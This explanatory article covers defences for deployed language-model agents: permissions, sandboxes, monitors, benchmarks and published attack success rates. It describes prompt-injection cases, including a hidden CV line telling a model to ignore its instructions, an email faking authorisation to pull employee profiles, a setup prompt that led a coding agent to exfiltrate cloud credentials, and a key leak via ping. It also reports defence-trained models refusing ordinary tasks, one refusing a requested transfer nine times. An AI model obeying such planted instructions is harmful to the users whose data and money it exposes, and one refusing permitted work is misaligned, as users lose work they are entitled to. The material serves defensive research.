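# Defending deployed language models at the application level: permissions, sandboxing, monitoring and hardening

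## How deployed language models are manipulated and where defences can sit

Application-level defence protects a deployed language model with measures in the software and services around it. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, but it becomes worth manipulating once a company connects it to an inbox, a bank account or a code repository. Users can persuade it to do things its operator never wanted, and strangers can manipulate it by leaving text where it will later read it. Developers train the model to refuse, but that training sometimes fails. They therefore also limit what the surrounding software will do at the model's request, using permission checks, sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit which files, programs and networks a process can reach), approval steps and monitoring.

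The model is distinct from the application and the platform. The application is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, credentials, storage and user interface. The platform is the service on which an application runs or reaches its users, such as a cloud host or the social networks where Meta's account-recovery assistant and the chatbot Grok operate. An attacker manipulates the model, but the harm happens in the application and the platform because they hold the passwords and carry out the actions.

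### One turn of an agent

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this loop, which would run as follows if a user asked a banking assistant to pay a bill saved as a file. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, in this case to read the file. The application reads the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then produces another tool call, for a payment, using the recipient and amount from the bill. The application makes the payment and reports the result to the model. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool.

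In this sequence, ordinary code executes each request, not the model. That code can check the request against a policy, ask a person, or decline. The application does not always control this code. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the application usually sees the call only after it has finished.

The loop also lets text written by outsiders reach the model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's inputs by how far designers usually trust them. The developer's standing instructions and the user's message are trusted, while whatever the tools return is untrusted. All of these inputs enter one shared context, so if the bill contains a sentence telling the assistant to send the money to a different account, that sentence reaches the model by the same route as the amount due.

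### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its own rules. For example, a user might ask a chatbot that refuses to swear to play a foul-mouthed pirate. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in text the model reads to make it do something its user or operator did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Unlike the user in a jailbreak, the recruiter wants the model to follow its original instructions and does not know that it has failed to do so.

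The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, when told to translate a sentence into French, would abandon the translation if the sentence itself ordered it to write something silly instead. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), by analogy with an old attack on databases. People soon used it for jailbreaks too, and Willison (2024) objected. By his definition, a prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the safety rules built into the model.

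In Goodside's demonstration, the attacker typed into the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can instead plant instructions in material that an application later retrieves for someone else. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attacker needs no account on the target system, only a place to put text that the system will read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository.

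Jailbreaks and indirect injections require different defences. Against a jailbreak, an application can rely on the limits of the user's own permissions. An indirect injection arrives during an innocent user's session, and that user may well be allowed to make the payment or send the file the attacker wants. The application then has to keep the model from using that user's permissions to follow instructions in outside text.

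### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison's analogy was to SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can add a command, such as one that deletes a table. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries. The program first sets the structure of the query, leaving a marked gap for the visitor's input, and sends that input separately. The database then treats the input as a value and never as a command.

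Older attacks followed a similar course. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that other people's browsers then run) as attacks where one channel carried both commands and data. Engineers controlled these attacks mostly by separating the two, and much less by improving detection of malicious input.

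In 2022, Willison hoped for the same fix for language models, a way to pass instructions and data as separate parameters. One GPT-3 model already accepted separate fields, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that the fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. The obstacle is that natural language has no clear boundary between commands and values, whereas SQL's grammar lets a parser tell where one ends and the other begins. A language model breaks everything it receives into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C points out that the model has no separate mechanisms for instructions and data.

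Developers wrap each part of a conversation in role tags, which label it as the operator's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output, and they train the model to give these labels different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels are reflected in the model's internal activations. They put identical passages of web text inside different tags and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify from the activations which tag surrounded a given token. Because the passages were identical, the probes could rely only on the effect of the tags. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

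With the correct tags, the probes estimated an 85% probability, on average, that the model's reasoning was reasoning. The figure was 83% with no tags and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text, so the style of the text had overridden its label. User-like text inside tool tags produced the same kind of result in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attack success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but when the researchers reworded injected text to remove the imitated style while keeping its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

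David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The usual remedy is to repair the program. If the model can't be repaired, designers have to decide how much privilege to give it. An application can still use the idea behind the SQL remedy by fixing the structure of an agent's actions before untrusted text arrives, although nobody can do this for the agent's prompt.

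### Sources, sinks and three places to defend

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows two terms from conventional security engineering. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attack needs both. In the banking example, the bill is the source and the payment tool is the sink. An assistant that reads bills but cannot pay them might still give a false summary, but it cannot move money. If an assistant pays only from a list the user typed in, a stranger has nowhere to insert instructions.

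Most useful agents have both, so a defence has to sit between them. OpenAI doubts that the obvious candidate, a filter that inspects incoming text, is enough, because the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering. They read like plausible business correspondence. Catching them is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context that would expose it.

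Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from 2026, divides the possible defences among three places:

- **The model.** System prompts, training, and classifiers that watch the model's inputs or behaviour all belong here. They shape what the agent tends to do, and they work only with some probability.
- **The environment.** This covers sandboxes, virtual machines, limits on file access, and egress controls, which restrict where a system may send data. These set a boundary on what the agent *can* do. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing running inside can leak it.
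- **The outside content the agent reads.** Web searches, plug-ins and MCP servers (programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a common connection standard) bring in text that the operator does not control. Vetting the connector does not vet what flows through it: a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass a malware check and then deliver a project description with planted instructions in it.

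Environmental limits, such as withholding a password from the model, help against more than prompt injection. Anthropic counts careless or malicious users and the model's own misbehaviour as risks alongside outside attackers, and these limits apply in all of these cases. A classifier trained to recognise injections may do nothing about a user who asks for something foolish or a model that finds its own way around an obstacle.

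### Chance and damage

A defence can reduce the chance of a failure or the damage it causes. Anthropic calls the worst possible damage the "blast radius". It says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius has kept growing because companies give agents more access as they become more capable.

Even a low chance of success per attempt may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, because some targets resist every phrasing and an attacker who learns from failures improves. Suppose the application refuses to send more than 50 dollars a day to new recipients. The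 attacker's chance of getting through is unchanged, but the loss from payments to new recipients cannot exceed 50 dollars a day. OpenAI notes that businesses already treat their human staff this way. A support worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so the refund system caps the amount.

Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests or ignore planted instructions, mainly lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while permissions and sandboxes mainly limit the damage if it does. The division is not clean, since a permission check that blocks a particular payment also prevents that attack from succeeding, but it explains why permissions and sandboxes are still needed when a model is better trained. These limits also stop the agent from doing some tasks it could otherwise do. David C suggests that a language model may not be suitable for the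 job if the remaining risk is too high.

### How researchers test a defence

A test of a defence needs to measure at least attack success rate and utility. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes with the defence in place. Attack success rate alone is not enough, because an agent that refuses every request would have a rate of zero without completing any legitimate tasks.

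Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces with working tools. Each workplace has user tasks, such as paying the bill in the example above, and attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace, which gives 629 security cases from 97 user tasks in the original version. Later releases are larger. *SecOPD* (2026), which evaluates a training-based defence, uses version 1.2.1, which has 949 security cases. All the added cases are in one workplace.

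| Environment | User tasks (2024) | Attacker goals (2024) | Cases (2024) | Cases (version 1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Averages over the two versions are not directly comparable because Workspace makes up 38% of the cases in the older version and 59% in the newer.

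In each case, the attacker's text is in something the agent will encounter during the task, such as an email or a web page. Fixed code then checks the state of the environment to see whether the agent transferred the money or sent the message. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report utility without attacks, utility under attack, and attack success.

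In an early experiment, they had GPT-4o, then a leading model, choose the tools it needed before it saw any untrusted text, and the application withheld the rest. Attack success fell to 7.5%, because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something. But in 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The bill is one such case, because paying it requires the payment tool.

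Attack success also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. A static attack uses the same prewritten text against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design and revise the text. Debenedetti and colleagues meant AgentDojo to take in new adaptive attacks over time, and warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any one attack. Many later evaluations used only its fixed attacks anyway. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this overstates the effectiveness of defences. Its attacker is a language model that proposes an injection, observes only whether it worked, and revises it. This attacker is fairly weak, since it can't see the defence's internals and gets few attempts. PIGuard, a classifier built to catch injections, had stopped every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised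 attacks got through. Five defences had kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on that agent. Only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did the same against the revised attacks.

AgentDojo has other gaps that affect how well its results apply to real deployments. Its tasks average about three steps, according to *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with longer tasks. Each attack takes place within a single session, so the scores don't cover instructions that stay in an agent's memory and reappear days later, which *Bad Memory* (2026) studies. The most awkward gap concerns tasks in which the user *wants* the agent to act on what it reads, for example by following the steps in a configuration file. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly lack such tasks, which favours defences that block outside text. These tasks are also riskier. Ma and colleagues found that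 attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and lets the content determine what the agent should do.

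## Training the model to refuse, and where it stops

Many defences aim to make the model itself harder to manipulate. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests and to give some sources of instructions more authority than others. The newest models resist far more attacks than those of a year ago, but persistent attackers still succeed. An attack can also arrive in the user's own message, which developers train the model to trust.

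### How the training works

A model should respond differently to a harmful request than to a planted instruction. If a user asks for help with fraud, the model should decline. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to forward the user's email, the model should ignore that instruction and write the summary. Refusing the whole task would be safe, but the user would not get the summary.

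The basic method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with the answers they want, then adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more likely. Preference training adds a wrong answer for comparison. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, describe how this works for SecAlign, a research defence against prompt injection. Its training data consists of 30,000 examples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In one example, the user asks for the contents of a file that includes an order to delete everything. The preferred answer declines to carry out instructions found in a file, and the rejected answer starts deleting. Training minimises the average of this quantity over the examples:

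−log σ( *β* × [ log(*P*(preferred) / *P*₀(preferred)) − log(*P*(rejected) / *P*₀(rejected)) ] )

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and *P*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β*, which is 0.1 for SecAlign, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.49.

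The formula has no term for harm or for who wrote the text. Training makes the model rely more on whatever features of the prompts help separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Those features may include the meaning of the planted instruction, or may only be words such as "ignore" and "override" that appear in many attacks.

In an instruction hierarchy, developers rank instructions by source, usually placing the operator's above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. They then train the model on examples in which the sources conflict, and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked one. StruQ, another research defence, puts instructions and outside text between different markers and fine-tunes the model on 50,000 pairs of benign and attack examples. Meta's version, Meta SecAlign, adds a separate "input" role for tool results and retrieved documents.

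Training makes the model tend to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee that it will. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of an instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini. In those tests, existing attacks that were not tailored to the defence scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means every attack succeeds.

### What refusals achieve in practice

In most attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT, the attacker tries to persuade the assistant to send private information from a conversation to someone else. Most of the attempts OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses. That is good evidence that the training works on real attacks, but it is little help in estimating how many succeed overall, because the known cases exclude any theft that nobody noticed.

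An email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 did much better, working half the time in tests where the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve and process employee profiles.

Unlike other defences, refusal training comes with the model, so a small team building a calendar assistant gets some protection without writing any security rules. The model can also use context that a simple rule would miss. A rule can detect that an email is going outside the company, but telling whether the user wanted to send it requires reading the conversation.

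Developers have to avoid needless refusals as well as dangerous answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better on both than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application, improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

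### Attack rates by model and setting

Developers publish system cards with new models, describing the models' capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards have broken down prompt-injection results by setting and by whether the company's added safeguards, such as classifiers, were on. VentureBeat and the blog SuperAlign report the figures for coding and for repeated attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of later results, compares that model with Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In the table, a computer-use agent operates a graphical interface, and a browser agent operates web pages.

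| Model | Setting | Attack success without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser use | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use, 1 attempt | 12.0% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Browser use | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Computer use, 1 attempt | 0.43% | – |
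| Mythos Preview | Browser use | 0.68% | 0% |

The same model can be very safe in one setting and easy to manipulate in another. Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts per scenario as a coding agent with terminal tools, but when it worked as a computer-use agent, more than one in six attacks succeeded on the first try. The added safeguards helped a lot in the browser but much less against repeated attacks on computer use. Mythos Preview was far more robust than Opus 4.6 even without the safeguards.

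Later models continued to improve, although the figures do not form a single trend. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. For coding, Digital Applied (2026), an agency's review of the same system card, gives attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 under adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 thus appears more vulnerable in coding than the older Opus 4.6. The most likely explanation is that the test was harder, so comparisons between system cards require caution. Anthropic later found that Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use. Anthropic released its current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

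OpenAI's results also vary by setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The security company NeuralTrust cites robustness scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 1.000 on connectors (ready-made links to outside services) and 0.910 on function calling (where the model calls tools the application defines). If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 9% of the function-calling attacks succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

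### What repeated attempts reveal

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic put the success rate at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. For Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Narisetty and colleagues give 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred, also from adaptive tests by Gray Swan. The scenarios may have differed, but a difference this large probably reflects real progress.

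A single attempt against Opus 4.5 has a probability *p* = 0.047 of succeeding. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

| Model | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
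| Opus 4.7 | 100 | about 10% | 5–6% |

The reported success rates for attacks on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance. The simplest explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If 37% of the scenarios for Opus 4.5 resisted every attempt, and each attempt in the other 63% had an independent 7.5% chance, the success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly the reported figures. Other mixtures would fit too, and a scenario that resists a hundred attempts might still fail against another attacker. Adaptive attackers also learn from failure, which should raise success rates above what independent attempts would produce, so the differences between scenarios must be large enough to outweigh that effect.

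The gap for Opus 4.7 is less informative because "roughly 0.1%" is a rounded figure. A true rate of 0.05% would give 5% at a hundred attempts, close to what Anthropic reported.

The average may not match any deployed agent's actual risk. In the simple model, an application that resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios is almost certain to fail within a hundred attempts, while others withstand the attempts. An operator would have to test its own application to find out which kind it has.

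### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of these defences had reported attack success near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, success rose above 90% against most of them, and human testers reached 100%. More than 95% of attacks succeeded against spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. Both defences change only the prompt. Training did not help much either, since Meta SecAlign failed 96% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues also cite separate work in which attackers used a model's internal gradients to optimise their text. These attacks scored close to 1.00 against StruQ on one benchmark, and 0.88 and 0.46 against SecAlign on two.

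These results are strong evidence against trusting a defence just because it stopped a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence about current commercial models. The study predates all the models in the tables above, and the low rates for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 come from adaptive tests. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds defences outside the model, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that training cannot offer a guarantee.

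### What defence training can cost

Training a model to be suspicious may make it worse at ordinary work. Li and Zhao tested this on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, allowing up to ten steps each. They inserted harmless phrases that resembled attacks into about 30% of the tool results and compared models with and without defence training. They also checked whether the model's first action was valid, since at that point it has received only its instructions and the task.

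| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Llama-3 with SecAlign was asked to find a quarterly report in a folder and replied that it had no access to files, although its instructions listed the file tools. Mistral with SecAlign checked a bank balance as requested, then refused nine times in a row to make the transfer the user wanted. The software around the model treated each refusal as a temporary error and retried until it reached the ten-step limit.

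Li and Zhao attribute this to the models learning the surface features of attacks as shortcuts. Their test on 61 harmless technical documents supports this explanation. StruQ on Llama-3 refused 43 of them, including one that explained how to "override" a default timeout. SecAlign on the same model refused only 1 of 30 documents that used words like "override" in ordinary contexts, but 14 of 31 that used them in a security context.

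Their own results do not support their broader claim that defence training "systematically destroys agent competence". Meta SecAlign completed 85.6% of tasks, one point less than the undefended Llama-3. When the researchers put tool results in the "input" role that Meta intended for them, completion rose to 89.7%. These small differences are uncertain because Meta SecAlign uses Llama-3.1 and the comparison model is the older Llama-3. StruQ on Llama-3 failed on the first action in 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of them, so most early failures were recoverable.

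The severe losses with SecAlign may come partly from its training examples. In the example about the file with a deletion order, the preferred answer refuses the order but does not do what the user asked, which was to list the file's contents. A model trained on many such answers could learn to refuse the task along with the attack. Better examples would reward completing the task while ignoring the planted order.

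Li and Zhao also conclude that defence training makes models *less* secure. On their set of 289 difficult attacks, undefended Llama-3 refused 82.7% and the SecAlign version only 26.7%. But they chose 160 of those attacks because undefended models refused them and defended ones did not, and the other 129 because those attacks beat several defences. Much of the gap therefore results from how the attacks were selected. They acknowledge that the set is for studying kinds of failure and cannot be used to estimate overall performance. Many of the attacks are also harmful requests made directly by users, which defences against planted text were not designed to stop.

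They also criticise the "input" role as circular, because they think an application would have to identify an attack before it could label it. This seems wrong for tool results. The application knows that a web page came from a browser tool, and can label it as outside text without knowing whether it is malicious. The problem does arise when a user pastes in text from elsewhere.

Li and Zhao tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, though they expect the same mechanism in larger ones. Their results show that crude defence training can ruin an agent built on a small model.

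### When the user delivers the attack

Instruction ranking assumes that an attack comes from a less trusted source than the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested an attack that came through the user instead. In a controlled exercise, the researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

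Training anchored on the user's intent cannot catch this attack, because the model has no direct access to that intent. It has only the message, which was a request to send the credentials. The employee did not want them sent, but nothing in the conversation showed this. The attacker's words arrived through the employee's account, with the employee's authority. Ranking instructions by source makes the problem worse, since a model that follows users more faithfully will also follow this prompt more faithfully.

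It might help to train the model instead to question any request to send credentials to an unfamiliar address, whoever makes it. But developers sometimes have good reasons to move credentials between systems, and the model may not be able to tell whether an address belongs to their employer. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that the only reliable defences were in the environment, where limits on file access could keep the credentials out of reach and egress controls could block their transmission.

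After the exercise, someone shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers then added a distinctive marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Will robust models be enough?

These results bear on a dispute about how much to rely on the model. One side expects that sufficiently robust models will make other defences largely unnecessary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues instead for treating the model as an operating system treats an unfamiliar program. The model can request any action, but trusted code outside it decides what to allow. The aim is to keep the system secure even if the model behaves badly, without assuming that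 it is malicious.

One argument for relying on robust models is that they are improving quickly. In computer use, the single-attempt attack success rate fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 0.43% for Mythos Preview, which came out about two months later. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. Companies already give human employees considerable authority, knowing that some will be fooled.

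The systems researchers reply that attackers have repeatedly defeated learned defences, first in image recognition and then in language models. They conjecture from this record that persistent attackers always will. Nobody has proved this, but their position doesn't depend on it. If agents read planted instructions a million times and each reading has a 0.1% chance of triggering a successful attack, the expected number of successful attacks is a thousand, whether or not the attempts are independent. Human employees are slower and less uniform, so a trick that works on one doesn't immediately work on thousands of others, as it can with copies of a model.

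*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that natural language is too ambiguous to be the only source of permission. "Deal with this bill" could mean pay it, dispute it or file it. If the model alone interprets the request, it also decides what the user has authorised. An explicit policy can set a separate limit, such as a maximum payment. The strongest objection is that someone still has to write that policy, and it must capture the same unclear intentions. The paper concedes this, calling the translation of intentions into correct policies an open research problem, and warns that using a language model to write the policy brings the uncertainty back.

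They also argue that model behaviour is too variable to be the last check on an action. A model may respond differently each time it sees the same request, and even a deterministic one can change its answer after a small edit to the input. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but attackers can get past both by optimising one part of their text against each. A fixed check applies the same rule every time. If its designers only narrow the set of permitted actions, everything already blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, as the mixed results for Mythos 5.1 illustrate.

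Supporters of robust models can answer that a consistent rule can still allow the wrong action. A rule that lets an assistant pay invoices will also let it pay a convincing fake. Rules that are too strict also stop useful work. An agent often has to follow instructions it finds in places such as a tool's documentation, and a blanket ban on outside instructions would prevent that. The systems researchers accept that their controls take engineering effort, slow the system down and prevent some tasks from being completed. They would still use the model for planning and judgement, and they welcome better training because it leaves less for the outer checks to catch.

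The disagreement is mainly about whether someone can specify the unacceptable actions in advance. This was easy in the phishing exercise, because a setup task had no need to send cloud credentials to an unknown address, and a block would have worked however persuasive the prompt was. It is much harder to write a rule for deciding which of two plausible invoices is genuine, so better judgement by the model would help more there. Robust models could be enough on their own where occasional mistakes are minor and reversible, but even a 0.1% failure rate is too high for actions that must never happen.

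Developers currently combine refusals with other safeguards against serious risks. OpenAI, for example, uses trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection to prevent cyber abuse of GPT-6 Astra.

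## Permission checks outside the model

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks each of an agent's actions against a policy before it takes effect. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. He set three requirements, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents: every action must pass through the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

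Each requirement rules out some tempting designs. If a banking assistant has a payment tool and a browser logged in to the bank's website, checking only the payment tool is not enough, because the assistant can also pay through the browser. A coding agent that can edit its own permissions file can disable its monitor. Under the size requirement, a few lines of code that compare a payment with a limit are better than a second language model that judges whether the payment looks reasonable, because nobody can verify how that model will judge every input.

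A monitor that meets all three requirements can still enforce a flawed policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains. Its developers had let the network command ping run without approval, so an instruction planted in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that ping performs.

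That policy allowed too much. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege, which says a component should have only the permissions its current task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a 1975 list of security principles. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that excess privilege contributed to at least six of eleven real attacks on agents.

### Narrower permissions in practice

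On May 1, 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) gives several examples of excess privilege, including a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Agents get this excess access when a developer gives them a single service account, an identity belonging to the software, with enough access to serve every user.

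Another example is an agent that installs security updates and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider who is not in the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider's do not. The deletion would fail if the agent acted with the permissions of the person making the request. This remedy is less effective against indirect prompt injections, which exploit the user's own permissions.

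Organisations can also limit how long credentials last and what they open. The guidance warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations share them among several agents or never change them. A token that opens one mailbox for ten minutes is much less useful to a thief. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes controls that let a user grant one-time access to sensitive information, and a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials.

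Short-lived permissions achieve little if the application checks them only when the agent starts. In one scenario from the guidance, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on used by a customer-support agent. Because the agent still relies on "allow" decisions made at start-up, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should require a new permission check for each request.

Read-only access is the simplest restriction. An agent that summarises an inbox does not need permission to send or delete mail. Even with read-only access, it could still leak data if it has another way to send data out.

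### A refund limit in figures

When an agent has to take risky actions, a limit on amounts or rates can contain the damage. OpenAI gives the example of a support worker whose refunds are capped. It doesn't include figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose an agent receives 100 manipulative refund requests and pays out $2,000 on each of 5. The company could train a model that attackers fool a tenth as often, or it could cap each refund at $50.

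| Defence | Successful requests | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Tenfold better model | 0.5 on average | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $50 cap | 5 | $50 | $250 |
| Both | 0.5 on average | $50 | $25 |

The cap also limits the worst case, however well the model did in tests. If attackers found a story that worked every time, 100 requests would cost $5,000 with the cap and $200,000 without it. But the cap has to apply to each customer over a period as well as to each request, or an attacker could split a $2,000 claim into forty claims of $50.

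With the cap, an honest customer who is owed $300 gets $50 at once and waits for a member of staff to approve the rest. If this happens to 80 honest customers and each review takes $10 of staff time, the reviews cost $800. That brings the cap's total cost to $1,050, slightly more than the expected loss with the better model. A company with many large legitimate refunds would want a higher cap, or one that rises for customers with a long purchase history.

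### How Progent writes and checks a policy

A refund cap stays the same from one task to the next. A tighter policy would allow only what the current task requires, so an assistant summarising email could not send any, even if the user will want it to an hour later. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces such policies automatically.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. One rule in the paper's example allows the tool send_slack_msg only when the recipient is "alice". When Progent blocks a call, it returns an error message by default so that the agent can try another way, but a rule can have it stop the agent or ask the user instead.

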